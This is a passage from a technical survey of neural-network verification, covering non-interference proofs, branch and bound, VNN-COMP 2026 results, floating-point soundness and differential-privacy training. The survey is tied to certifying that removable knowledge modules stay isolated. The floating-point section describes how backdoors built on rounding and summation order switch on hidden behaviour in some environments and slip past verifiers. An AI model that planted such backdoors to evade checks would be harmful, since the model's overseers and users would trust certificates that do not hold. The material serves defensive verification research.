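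The slope α can differ from neuron to neuron, and a method called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to tighten the final bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 is valid, so a poor choice makes the bound looser but never wrong. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) presents a new C++ implementation. On a graphics processor, it ran roughly two to three times as fast as the standard implementation, with similar or tighter bounds.

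### Comparing two runs

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced non-interference in 1982 as a security property of computer systems. Showing a violation requires comparing two runs. An output of 0.4, for example, is evidence of interference only if a different secret gives a different output for the same input p.

An ordinary specification concerns one run at a time, but a simple construction turns two runs into one:

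1. Make two copies of the network with identical weights.
2. Feed the same p to both copies, and give them separate secrets s and s′.
3. Subtract one output from the other, which gives D(p, s, s′) = N(p, s) − N(p, s′).
4. Have a verifier check that D = 0 for all permitted values of p, s and s′.

D is a neural network about twice the size of N, so an existing verifier can handle it. How well this works depends on how the verifier treats the two copies of N. Plain interval bounds don't account for both copies receiving the same p. With all three inputs between 0 and 1, they put each copy between −0.02 and 1.02, and hence D between −1.04 and 1.04.

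A method that tracks the difference between the copies gives a tighter bound. The public input cancels, so the inputs to the two first-term ReLUs differ by at most 0.02, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference. The subtracted terms also differ by at most 0.02, so D lies within ±0.04. This still doesn't prove non-interference, but linear bounds do, because they give exactly 0 for D.

The proof covers only the stated region. At p = −0.01, the output is 0 when s = 0 and ReLU(0.01) − 0.02 = −0.01 when s = 1. If p falls even slightly below zero in the deployed system, the secret affects the output.

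### Splitting into cases

If p instead ranges from −1 to 1 while the secrets stay between 0 and 1, exact non-interference is false, but the two copies never differ by more than 0.02. Linear bounds cannot prove this limit, because the input to the first ReLU, z = p + 0.02s, now ranges from −1 to 1.02, which makes this neuron unstable in both copies. Even the best straight lines prove only that D lies within about ±0.51.

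Branch and bound solves the problem by splitting each unstable neuron into its two cases. Writing z′ for p + 0.02s′, there are four combinations:

| z | z′ | D equals | Range of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| not negative | not negative | 0 | 0 |
| not positive | not positive | 0.02(s′ − s) | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| not negative | not positive | z′ | −0.02 to 0 |
| not positive | not negative | −z | 0 to 0.02 |

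D stays within ±0.02 in all four cases, which proves the property. On a larger network, the verifier computes bounds for each case, drops the cases it has proved and splits the rest further. This procedure is complete for a ReLU network because the number of neurons to split is finite, but n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

A complete method can therefore prove less in practice than an incomplete one. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) ran several methods on 40 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. A commercial library's interval bounds proved none of them. An exact analysis proved 17 and ran out of time on another 17. An approximate analysis, which describes regions more precisely than intervals do, proved 19 and took less than a second per problem on average.

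### How hard the problem is

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that checking non-interference is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, the proof is a public input and two secrets that give different outputs. A problem in co-NP is complete if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in co-NP.

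To prove completeness, Wurm turns a logical formula of m clauses, all of which must be true, into a small ReLU network that counts the true clauses, subtracts m − 1 and applies a final ReLU. The output is 1 at any assignment of true and false that satisfies the formula. If no assignment does, the output is 0 everywhere, including at inputs between true and false. When every input is treated as secret, non-interference means that the output is constant, which holds exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly recognise every unsatisfiable formula, which most computer scientists believe no method can do.

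This result concerns the worst case, so a particular trained network may be easy to verify, as the cancelling example is. The result also assumes fixed weights, and uncertain weights make verification even harder.

Monotonicity here means that a risk score never falls when a warning signal rises. Checking this property for an arbitrary trained ReLU network is also co-NP-complete. Wurm therefore considers it reasonable to build monotonicity into the architecture, for example by using positive weights.

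### Exact and tolerant versions

Wurm argues that exact non-interference is the wrong specification for a trained model. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will learn some dependence on it and fail the test, even though that dependence is typically far too small to matter. Practitioners want the output not to depend appreciably on the secret.

The tolerant version that Wurm proposes compares two groups of inputs, for instance those with and without a protected attribute. Every output from one group must be within a distance δ of some output from the other, and vice versa. The switch from "every" to "some" makes the problem harder in theory. Complexity theorists arrange such problems in levels, with one more switch at each level, and exact non-interference belongs to the first. Wurm proves that the tolerant problem belongs to the second level and conjectures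 that it is as hard as any problem there. Current verifiers cannot settle it with a single query.

However, allowing a tolerance does not have to make verification harder. One can instead require |N(p, s) − N(p, s′)| ≤ δ for all p, s and s′, as in the four-case proof above. This condition has no existential quantifier, so checking it stays in co-NP by a general lemma in Wurm's paper.

The pairwise condition is also the safer choice when an observer knows the public input. Suppose the output is |p − s|, where the public input p lies between 0 and 1 and the secret s is either 0 or 1. The possible outputs cover the whole range from 0 to 1 for either value of s, so the network passes the group comparison even with δ = 0. But anyone who knows p can work out s from the output, except when p = ½. The pairwise test detects this because, at p = 0, changing s changes the output by 1.

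An observer who sees the exact output can tell two secrets apart however slightly their outputs differ, so a small tolerance δ limits leakage only if rounding or noise hides differences of that size.

### Other properties of several runs

Computer scientists call a property that compares several runs a hyperproperty. In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) give a general method for checking such properties with existing verifiers. They add two small helper networks to the network being checked, both constructed by hand to be exact. One generates the inputs to compare. The other uses these inputs and the resulting outputs to compute a score that is negative exactly when the outputs violate the property. The verifier then has to prove that the score is never negative. For tolerant non-interference, the generator would turn (p, s, s′)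 into the pairs (p, s) and (p, s′), and the score would be δ − |N(p, s) − N(p, s′)|.

Such a specification is easy to get wrong. In Boetius and Leue's monotonicity example, the generator orders two values of one input but lets the other inputs differ between the two runs. Under a literal reading, the output then could not depend on those other inputs. The intended property requires both runs to share them, just as the two copies share p in the non-interference check.

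Fairness researchers test a related property called dependency fairness, which a classifier satisfies if changing a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex, never changes the predicted class. This is non-interference for the class instead of the exact output, so small changes in the underlying scores matter only near the boundary between classes. In *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2020) certify this property by dividing the input space into regions that a computer can analyse independently. Within each region, the analysis works backwards from each class to find the inputs that lead to it, then checks whether people who differ only in the sensitive attribute can receive different classes. If the whole space is fair, the method proves it. Otherwise, it describes the biased regions and calculates how much of the space they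 occupy. For a certificate of isolation, a similar description would be more useful than a report that certification failed, because a designer could exclude the affected inputs.

Tumlin and colleagues certified fairness around individual records in census data. Their two classifiers were tiny, one with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons and the other with a single hidden layer of 50. When only the sensitive attribute could change, they certified 89% and 87% of the records, in less than a second each. When the other features could also change by up to 0.10, the figures fell to 22% and 27%.

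Until recently, the standard file format for specifications was an obstacle to this kind of work. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that it could refer to only one network at a time, and could not state hyperproperties or conditions on hidden neurons without special tools. A new version, released in 2026, allows several networks in one specification.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

An annual competition gives the best overall picture of what verifiers can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools and a main track of 3,373 problems. Each problem has a network, a specification and a time limit, usually seconds or minutes. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It decided 3,164 problems (94%), proving that the specification holds in 1,982 and finding counterexamples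 in 1,182.

Its results varied widely between sets of problems:

| Task | Type of network | Weights | Inputs that can vary | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | Convolutional | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Checking generated images | Convolutional or vision transformer | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
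| Image classification, short time limit | Fully connected | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| Image classification, 100 classes | Convolutional | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

A network's number of weights is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The image-generation networks are among the largest, but only five of their inputs can vary, each within a small range. Most of the specifications for image classifiers concern robustness, meaning that small changes to the pixels must not change the predicted class.

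The overall figure of 94% does not predict whether a verifier will succeed on a new network. Almost a third of the problems involve a classifier with about 4,000 weights, which raises the average, but the organisers of some sets removed the easiest problems. One set of 60 deliberately includes problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve within 1,000 seconds, and it decided 38 of them in the competition. Those networks had been trained to be easier to verify, yet α,β-CROWN had still run out of time on 5% of 60,000 test properties.

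Much of the progress comes from branch and bound, which splits a problem into subproblems. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but produced only 544 proofs.

A sound method can still have an unsound implementation. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one for the winner. They counted none for Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 problems decided. Two researchers had created Vibecheck in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. In the long term, the organisers aim to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

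### The gap to language models

The competition's benchmark for transformers contains two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 weights and two or three layers. Their designers made them unusually small and replaced the standard normalisation layers to make verification feasible. The specifications allow each colour value of a pixel to change by at most 1/255. The main body of GRAM, the model with removable virology and cybersecurity modules, has about 800 million weights, more than 10,000 times as many as either classifier. Leading commercial models are even larger.

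The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million weights, so verifiers can at least load networks within a factor of ten of GRAM's size. But only 18 of the problems use it, and in some of those only a single pixel changes.

The competition also has a language benchmark. A model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. The verifier checks only a small classifier that takes these 30 numbers and decides, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The proof covers a box around the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases, but a new paraphrase could fall outside that box.

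Some tools accept transformers, but according to Tumlin and colleagues, NNV3 does not yet handle attention or models that generate text token by token. Research has begun on language models larger than those in the competition, for example in *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026). The competition's figures nevertheless suggest that soundly verifying a whole language model over a useful range of inputs is several orders of magnitude away.

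The other obstacle is the specification, which a faster verifier would not provide. Non-interference has an exact formula, but "this model knows no virology" has none because nobody has mathematically defined which texts would reveal such knowledge. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the same difficulty for images, where no formula separates realistic inputs from noise. The usual substitute is to specify small regions around known examples, which leaves everything between those regions uncovered.

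Verification currently suits small components at a boundary better than whole language models. For example, a verifier could prove that a small gate's output does not depend on a secret signal, or that a filter rejects every input in a given region.

Tumlin and colleagues offer a statistical alternative for networks too large for sound analysis. They sample inputs, run the network and estimate a region that should contain its outputs. For an object detector, 9,230 samples per property were enough to conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that at least 99.9% of new inputs from the same source would give outputs inside the region. The computation required depends mainly on how long the network takes to run, so the approach can handle much larger models. As with other random tests, the guarantee does not cover inputs an adversary picks.

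### Proofs that use knowledge of the mechanism

General-purpose verifiers do not use any explanation of what a network has learned, although such an explanation can make a proof much shorter. In the cancelling example, once someone notices that both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, one line of algebra replaces the search.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on trained transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights and activations, how it performs its task. Each transformer had one layer and one attention head, and had learned to output the largest of K numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but the length of this proof grows exponentially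 with K.

The trained networks solve the task by attending more to larger numbers and copying the number that receives the most attention. A shorter proof can use the fact that attention computes a weighted average. In outline, once the largest number and the last number are fixed, the worst case repeats a single value in the remaining positions. The proof then only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers, whose count grows with 64³ (about 262,000) instead of 64⁴.

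Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies of different lengths and tried them on models from 151 random seeds. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model's mechanism, and a more faithful account of that mechanism gave a higher guaranteed accuracy. A mistaken explanation makes the guarantee weaker, possibly so weak that it is worthless, but cannot make it false, because the proof has to allow for everything in the weights that the explanation leaves out.

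Those leftovers are also the main obstacle to verifying larger models. They are small irregularities in the trained weights with no apparent pattern. A short proof cannot cover each one separately, so it has to assume that they all combine in the worst possible way. The resulting allowances for error add up with each step of the calculation and can use up the whole margin between the right answer and the alternatives.

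Later work has extended the approach to other small networks. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their proof ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Earlier explanations of the same kind of network yielded no meaningful guarantee, which suggests that they had missed something important.

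In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the layers of ReLU neurons that follow attention in most transformers. They found that, in a network that had learned addition on a clock face, these neurons approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle to the area under a curve. They used this explanation to seek a bound on the layer's behaviour that could be computed in time proportional to its number of weights, without checking every pair of inputs.

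All three studies concern average accuracy on a finite list of inputs, on tasks simple enough that people already know the correct answer. A proof of isolation would have to cover the worst case, including inputs on which the learned mechanism fails.

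## Whether a proof carries over to the deployed or retrained network

A property proved for a network can fail in the program that users run. A verifier's proof applies to a function on real numbers, but the program rounds after almost every operation, adds numbers in an order that depends on the software and hardware, and often stores the weights in fewer bits than training used.

In the earlier network N(p, s) = ReLU(p + 0.02s) − 0.02·ReLU(s), the two effects of the secret s cancel for inputs between 0 and 1, so N = p. A computer that keeps only three significant digits returns 1 for p = 1 and s = 0. For p = 1 and s = 0.1, it rounds 1.002 to 1.00, subtracts 0.002 and returns 0.998, so the output depends on the secret. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven digits, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. For p = 1 and s = 0.2, it returns about 0.99999994. The proof of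 exact non-interference is still correct, but it does not apply to the program. A proof with a tolerance of 0.001 would apply, provided it allowed for rounding.

### Rounding, precision and order

Monotonicity can fail in the same way. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign(x) = x/(|x| + 1), an activation function that never decreases over the real numbers. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2⁻²⁰ apart near 15, but twice as far apart just above 16. If x is 15 + 3 × 2⁻²⁰, the denominator should be 16 + 3 × 2⁻²⁰, but no 32-bit number has that value, so the computer rounds it up to 16 + 4 × 2⁻²⁰. The result is 0.93749994, which is lower than the 0.9375 at x = 15. Positive weights with the activation max(0, z) avoid this problem if the terms are always added in the same order, because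 rounding never makes the larger of two numbers the smaller.

An attacker can amplify even errors this small. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact real-valued output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program could produce.

Their attacks rely on the way rounding changes a sum depending on the precision and the order of addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. Order matters even at the same precision. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³ gives 512, but if 2⁵³ comes first, rounding removes every 1 and the result is 0. A neuron with these weights gives different outputs in different environments, and an attacker can use it to switch on hidden behaviour in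 one of them.

Szász and colleagues added such backdoors to a handwritten-digit classifier, which was 98.11% accurate with the backdoor off and 0.11% accurate with it on. They ran ten verifier set-ups on 100 images. A practically sound verifier would have certified none of them as robust.

| Backdoor | What switches it on | Test environments that did so | Verifier set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
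| Precision | A different number format | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Order 1 | Many orders of addition | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order 2 | A huge number in the first half of the sum | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order 3 | A huge number in first or second place | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

With one software library on a GPU, increasing the batch size from 1 to 10 turned off the first order backdoor.

The third order backdoor is a stricter test than the others because none of the eight environments triggered it. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should catch it anyway, because it is very hard to list every order a complex system might use. They designed all these networks to mislead verifiers, so the results don't provide a failure rate for honestly trained ones. But the attack is directly relevant to certifying a model from an untrusted supplier, which a certificate may have to cover.

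Interval bounds are practically sound if the program is deterministic and the verifier follows its exact order of operations, precision and rounding rules. If the order can vary, the verifier must find the worst order for each sum, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard. They mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative because its rounding error has a known limit.

### Verifying the code itself

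A general software verifier can analyse the program directly, including its rounding. To test this, Manino and colleagues assembled 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 weights. About half of the programs violate their stated property. They ran eight verifiers on each program for up to 15 minutes. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest.

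CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but also 121 incorrect ones. ESBMC, which the researchers help to develop, gave 162 correct verdicts and no incorrect ones. Its 2025 version gave 231 correct and 10 incorrect verdicts, and its 2026 version gave 114 correct and none incorrect, so the tool has not improved steadily. Size was the main obstacle. On average, the tools solved 42% of the problems about single layers with at most ten inputs, but only 3% of the problems in one set of networks from the neural network verification competition and 0% in another.

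Those competition problems also give some evidence about ordinary networks. Of 208 problems with a known counterexample over the real numbers, 206 still had a working counterexample after Manino and colleagues translated the network into C. This is reassuring about counterexamples but is weaker evidence about proofs, because a proof must hold at every input, including those where the margin is smallest.

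A verifier is also a program, so its code can likewise differ from its algorithm. VERAPAK, for instance, divides an input region into boxes and checks each one separately, so a missing box would invalidate the result without warning. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) proved the dividing procedure correct for real numbers rather than floating-point numbers, because floating-point proofs were too demanding for their proof tool. They use targeted tests to check that the Python code behaves like the procedure they proved correct.

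### When the weights change

Fine-tuning, pruning and quantization all change the verified weights. If fine-tuning moves the first 0.02 in the example to 0.021, N = p + 0.001s and exact non-interference no longer holds. If pruning sets the second 0.02 to zero but keeps the first, the secret can change the output by up to 0.02. Quantization rounds weights to a coarser grid. It preserves the cancellation if both values round to the same number, but may break it if the two layers use different grids.

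A proof based on a missing connection is more likely to carry over, because pruning only removes connections and quantizing the weights adds none. But quantizing the activations can add a path. If a language model rounds its activations to 8 bits and sets the scale by the largest value anywhere in the passage, a later token can change the rounding of an earlier token's activations, even though the causal mask is intact.

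A proof with a margin can also carry over after a small change in the weights. If a verifier has shown that a score always stays at least 0.3 above its required minimum, and the new weights never lower the score by more than 0.1, the property still holds with a margin of at least 0.2. The 0.1 bound needs its own proof, because comparing the two versions on test inputs doesn't guarantee the bound for other inputs. A verifier can try to prove this bound by subtracting one version's output from the other's, as it does when comparing two secrets.

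### Reusing parts of an old proof

Repeating a whole verification after every update is expensive, so researchers have looked for parts of the old proof that can speed up the new one. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, reuse regions of activations, which they call templates:

1. On the original network, draw a box around the activations at an intermediate layer.
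2. Enlarge the box for as long as the verifier can prove that every point in it leads to an acceptable output.
3. After the weights change, adjust the box and check it again with the new later layers.
4. For each new query, calculate bounds only up to that layer. If they fit inside the box, the property holds and the verifier can stop.

The third step keeps the method sound, because a template that is valid for the old weights may be invalid for the new ones. The median speed-up was 1.55 times for quantized image classifiers (maximum 4.1) and 1.48 times for pruned ones (maximum 2.8). A transferred proof can still fail in deployment, because the underlying verifier, DeepZ, missed two of the backdoors that Szász and colleagues planted.

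*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reuses the case splits from an earlier branch-and-bound proof. Each split is on whether the input to a ReLU is negative, so the old cases still cover every possibility after the weights change, as long as the architecture is the same. The verifier only has to prove each case again.

For instance, the four cases that proved a limit of 0.02 for the example network still prove that limit after the first 0.02 in the network becomes 0.021, although exact non-interference no longer holds for p between 0 and 1.

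In a worked example by Ugare and colleagues, verification from scratch took nine bound calculations. Starting from the final cases of the earlier proof reduced this to five, and dropping a split that had helped little reduced it to three. On average, their tool was 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. Its best single result was a 43-fold speedup. They also prove that the old cases suffice if the weight changes stay below a certain limit, but the verifier may have to split further if the changes are larger.

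*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a verifier that stores conflicts found in earlier searches and uses them to avoid repeating work on related queries.

Reuse does not always save time. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) tested templates on image classifiers with 750,000 queries per network. An existing method with templates at fixed layers ran up to 1.91 times as fast as verification without reuse on some networks, but was 1% to 14% slower on others. In a network with L layers, a template at layer k that covers a share ρ of the queries saves about ρ(L − k)/L of the work, so reuse saves time only if making and checking templates takes less work than that.

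Different queries can make different neurons unstable, so a template that covers many queries has to include all their unstable neurons, which can make its bounds too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues therefore wrote a program that tries 200 sample queries first, then chooses where to put templates or does without them. It was 1.13 times as fast on average as the fixed method. Where templates could not help, it still added 1.6% to the running time on average.

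This study shared proofs between queries about the same image on an unchanged network, so it did not measure transfer to new weights. Diverse unstable neurons would probably make that transfer difficult too, since a template would also have to cover the activations shifted by the new weights.

### Proofs for a range of weights

Another option is to prove the property in advance for all weights within small intervals around their trained values. Such a proof would cover small updates, memory faults and imprecise analog hardware without a new verification each time.

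Wurm proves that deciding whether some weights in the box lead to an unsafe output is complete for the existential theory of the reals. This means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably harder. The result holds even for purely linear networks, whose nodes only add up weighted inputs. The usual verification problems for these networks are easy when the weights are fixed.

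Unknown weights make the problem harder because they are multiplied by other unknowns. When the weight is a known number, a term such as 0.02s is a straight line in s. When the weight w is also unknown, ws is a product of two unknowns. For example, if the number 1 passes through two connections in a row, with weights w₁ and w₂, the output is w₁w₂. Requiring this output to be 1 forces w₂ = 1/w₁, which is a curve. Wurm combines such conditions with sums like w₁ + w₂ = w₃, which together can express the general polynomial problem. The only input in this construction is always 1, so all the difficulty comes from the weights.

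Making the boxes smaller does not help in general, because the problem remains as hard when their width shrinks in proportion to any fixed power of the number of weights. The hardness proof requires the network to use some weights in two places, as convolutional layers do. Wurm leaves open the cases where each weight has its own box and is used only once, and where only one weight is uncertain.

This is a worst-case result, and some boxes are easy to check. In the example, suppose the two weights of 0.02 are replaced by any w₁ and w₂ between 0.019 and 0.021. For p and s between 0 and 1, the output is p + (w₁ − w₂)s, so changing the secret s changes the output by at most 0.002. Interval methods can find bounds like this automatically. To cover fine-tuning, someone would also have to prove that the permitted amount of training cannot move the weights out of the box.

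### What the certificate should fix

A certificate based on formal verification should identify the exact program it covers and list the events that end its validity.

| Item | What to record | Events that void the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A cryptographic hash of the final file, after pruning and quantization | Fine-tuning, repair or another round of quantization, unless the proof covers the new weights |
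| Arithmetic | Number formats, rounding rules and the code for functions such as exp | A change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, or a new mathematics library |
| Runtime | Hardware, software versions, batch size and order of additions | A library update, a new processor or a different batch size |
| Inputs | The region that the proof covers | Use on inputs outside that region |

The last row matters even if the model doesn't change. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, a paper on autonomous driving, lists both newly encountered inputs and fine-tuning as events that can invalidate an earlier result.

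Developers can fix all four items for a small gate or filter by compiling it to run on one processor thread with a set order of operations. This is harder for a large language model, because its operator may change the batch size as demand changes. The proof would then have to cover every order of operations that could occur, and Szász and colleagues knew of no verifier that could guarantee this.

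## Proofs about the training procedure, and audits that test them

A proof can also analyze the training run instead of the finished weights, and bound how much any piece of data could have affected them. This doesn't require inspecting the network, so the proof is no harder for a billion weights than for a thousand.

### Differential privacy

Suppose a developer trains a model on a dataset D, and compares this with a run on D′, which lacks one record. Training involves random choices, so each dataset could lead to many different models. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

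Pr[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ A] + δ

for every set A of possible results and every two datasets that differ in one record, whichever of them has the extra record.

Apart from δ, including the record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. For ε = 2 this factor is about 7.4, so an observer who is initially 50% confident that the record was in the data can become at most about 88% confident (7.4/8.4) by studying the weights. For ε = 8 the factor is about 3,000. The term δ allows rare exceptions. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0, so δ has to be tiny.

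The guarantee also survives any later computation that does not use the data again. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) call this immunity to post-processing in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*. Pruning, quantization and any amount of fine-tuning on other texts cannot weaken the guarantee, which makes it stronger than most persistence claims. But if the later training data include the same record, the privacy losses from the two runs add up.

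### How DP-SGD limits each record

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Each training step works as follows:

1. Put each record into the batch with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to length C at most, by dividing it by max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
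5. Update the weights with the noisy sum, usually after dividing it by the batch size.

Because of clipping, adding or removing a record moves the sum by at most C, however long that record's gradient was originally. If σ = 10, C is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, so one step reveals little about the record. Random sampling reduces this further, because a record has no effect on a step whose batch leaves it out.

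Adding up the ε of every step gives a simple bound on the total privacy loss, and programs called privacy accountants calculate tighter bounds. The proof holds whatever the network learns, but it requires each gᵢ to depend on record i alone. Batch normalisation breaks this condition because it makes each gᵢ depend on other records in the batch.

### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with 1 billion weights, trained with DP-SGD from the start. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps, with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences. Large batches help because the sum of the gradients grows with batch size while the noise stays the same size.

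The noise multiplier σ was only 0.61, so the guarantee's strength comes largely from sampling. If the sequences cover the whole dataset of 13 trillion tokens, they number about 12.7 billion, and each appears in roughly one batch in 25,000.

Sinha and colleagues also tested for memorisation. They took about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens of each and compared its continuation with the next 50. They found no exact or approximate copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model they compared had produced some.

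The cost in quality was large:

| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

GPT-2 dates from 2019. Some of the gap to Gemma 3 probably has other causes, since VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 recipe.

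*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) reports that private fine-tuning also reduces factual accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on Wikipedia articles that included AI topics from after its original training, then had it write articles on those topics. An automated checker judged 37.7% of the model's claims correct after fine-tuning without privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16, and 31.6% at ε = 8. The model scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it had learned nothing measurable about these topics.

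### Why a subject is not a record

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence, and a long document fills several. The developers also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy separately. For k related sequences, applying the definition k times in a row gives

ε_k = kε,  δ_k = δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

With ε = 2, the factor is 7.4 for one sequence, 55 for two and about 1.2 million for seven. At 13 sequences, δ_k exceeds 1, so the rule no longer guarantees anything.

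A calculation specific to DP-SGD might give tighter bounds for small groups, but it could not provide a useful guarantee for thousands of virology papers. If a model learned virology from them, its answers would differ plainly from those of a model trained without them, and differential privacy for the whole group would rule out that difference.

DP-SGD is meant to suppress what only one record contains and keep what many records share. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact has to recur several times before a privately trained model learns it. Someone who wants virology to be removable needs nearly the opposite, a way to remove what many records share. A developer could treat the whole virology collection as a single record, but the noise would then have to hide everything the collection taught, and leaving the collection out of training would be simpler.

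The proof also starts only after a program called the tokenizer has split the text into tokens. VaultGemma uses an earlier tokenizer made without differential privacy, so the guarantee does not cover whatever the tokenizer reveals about the data used to make it.

### Training on data that never meet

Differential privacy leaves every record some influence on the model, because with ε = 0 the model could not learn. To give a record exactly zero influence on part of a system, developers can keep it out of that part's training data. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced SISA, which divides the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each and combines their answers by vote.

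The graph argument for isolation applies here to the training run instead of the finished network. No path leads from a record to the weights of another shard's model, whatever the record contains. To remove a record, the operator retrains one model without it. The resulting system has the same probability distribution as one that never trained on the record. SISA also saves checkpoints as it feeds in each shard's data, so retraining can start from the last checkpoint before the record was added.

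With 20 shards, this made removal 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times as fast on images of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on each. On ImageNet, a harder image dataset, removal was 1.36 times as fast, but accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model was trained on too little data. Starting every model from the same pretrained network reduced that drop to about two points. But the data used to pretrain the network then influence every model, and retraining one shard's model cannot remove that influence.

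The step that combines the models' outputs needs the same care. A majority vote has no trained weights, so it needs no retraining when someone withdraws data. Bourtoule and colleagues also considered a controller that learns which model to trust, but it would have needed retraining whenever someone withdrew data it had learned from, and it improved accuracy only modestly.

Random shards work poorly for removing a subject, since virology papers would end up in all 20. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) divide the data by source instead. They trained a public model with 7 billion weights, then simulated seven owners of closed datasets such as news, code and mathematics. Each owner copied the public model's feedforward layers into a new expert, then trained only this expert and a vector rᵢ that the router uses to score it. The rest of the model stayed frozen. To combine the experts,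 the developers stack the vectors into one router matrix, and the router sends each token to the four highest-scoring experts. Deleting an expert and its vector leaves the model that the others would have built without that owner.

An optional last step weakens this guarantee. Each owner trains a classifier on its closed data to find similar public documents, and the developers use these to tune all the router vectors together. Closed data can then affect other owners' vectors through the choice of documents. The tuning also runs with every expert in place, so the vectors adapt to experts that someone may later delete. Skipping the step keeps the separation exact and lowered the average score only from 52.4 to 51.3. Fine-tuning the shared layers after joining the experts would also let closed data influence those layers, even if the fine-tuning text is harmless, because their gradients depend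 on the experts' outputs.

| Training data | Weights a record can reach | Where the parts meet |
|---|---|---|
| Any record in DP-SGD | All, by a limited amount | Throughout training |
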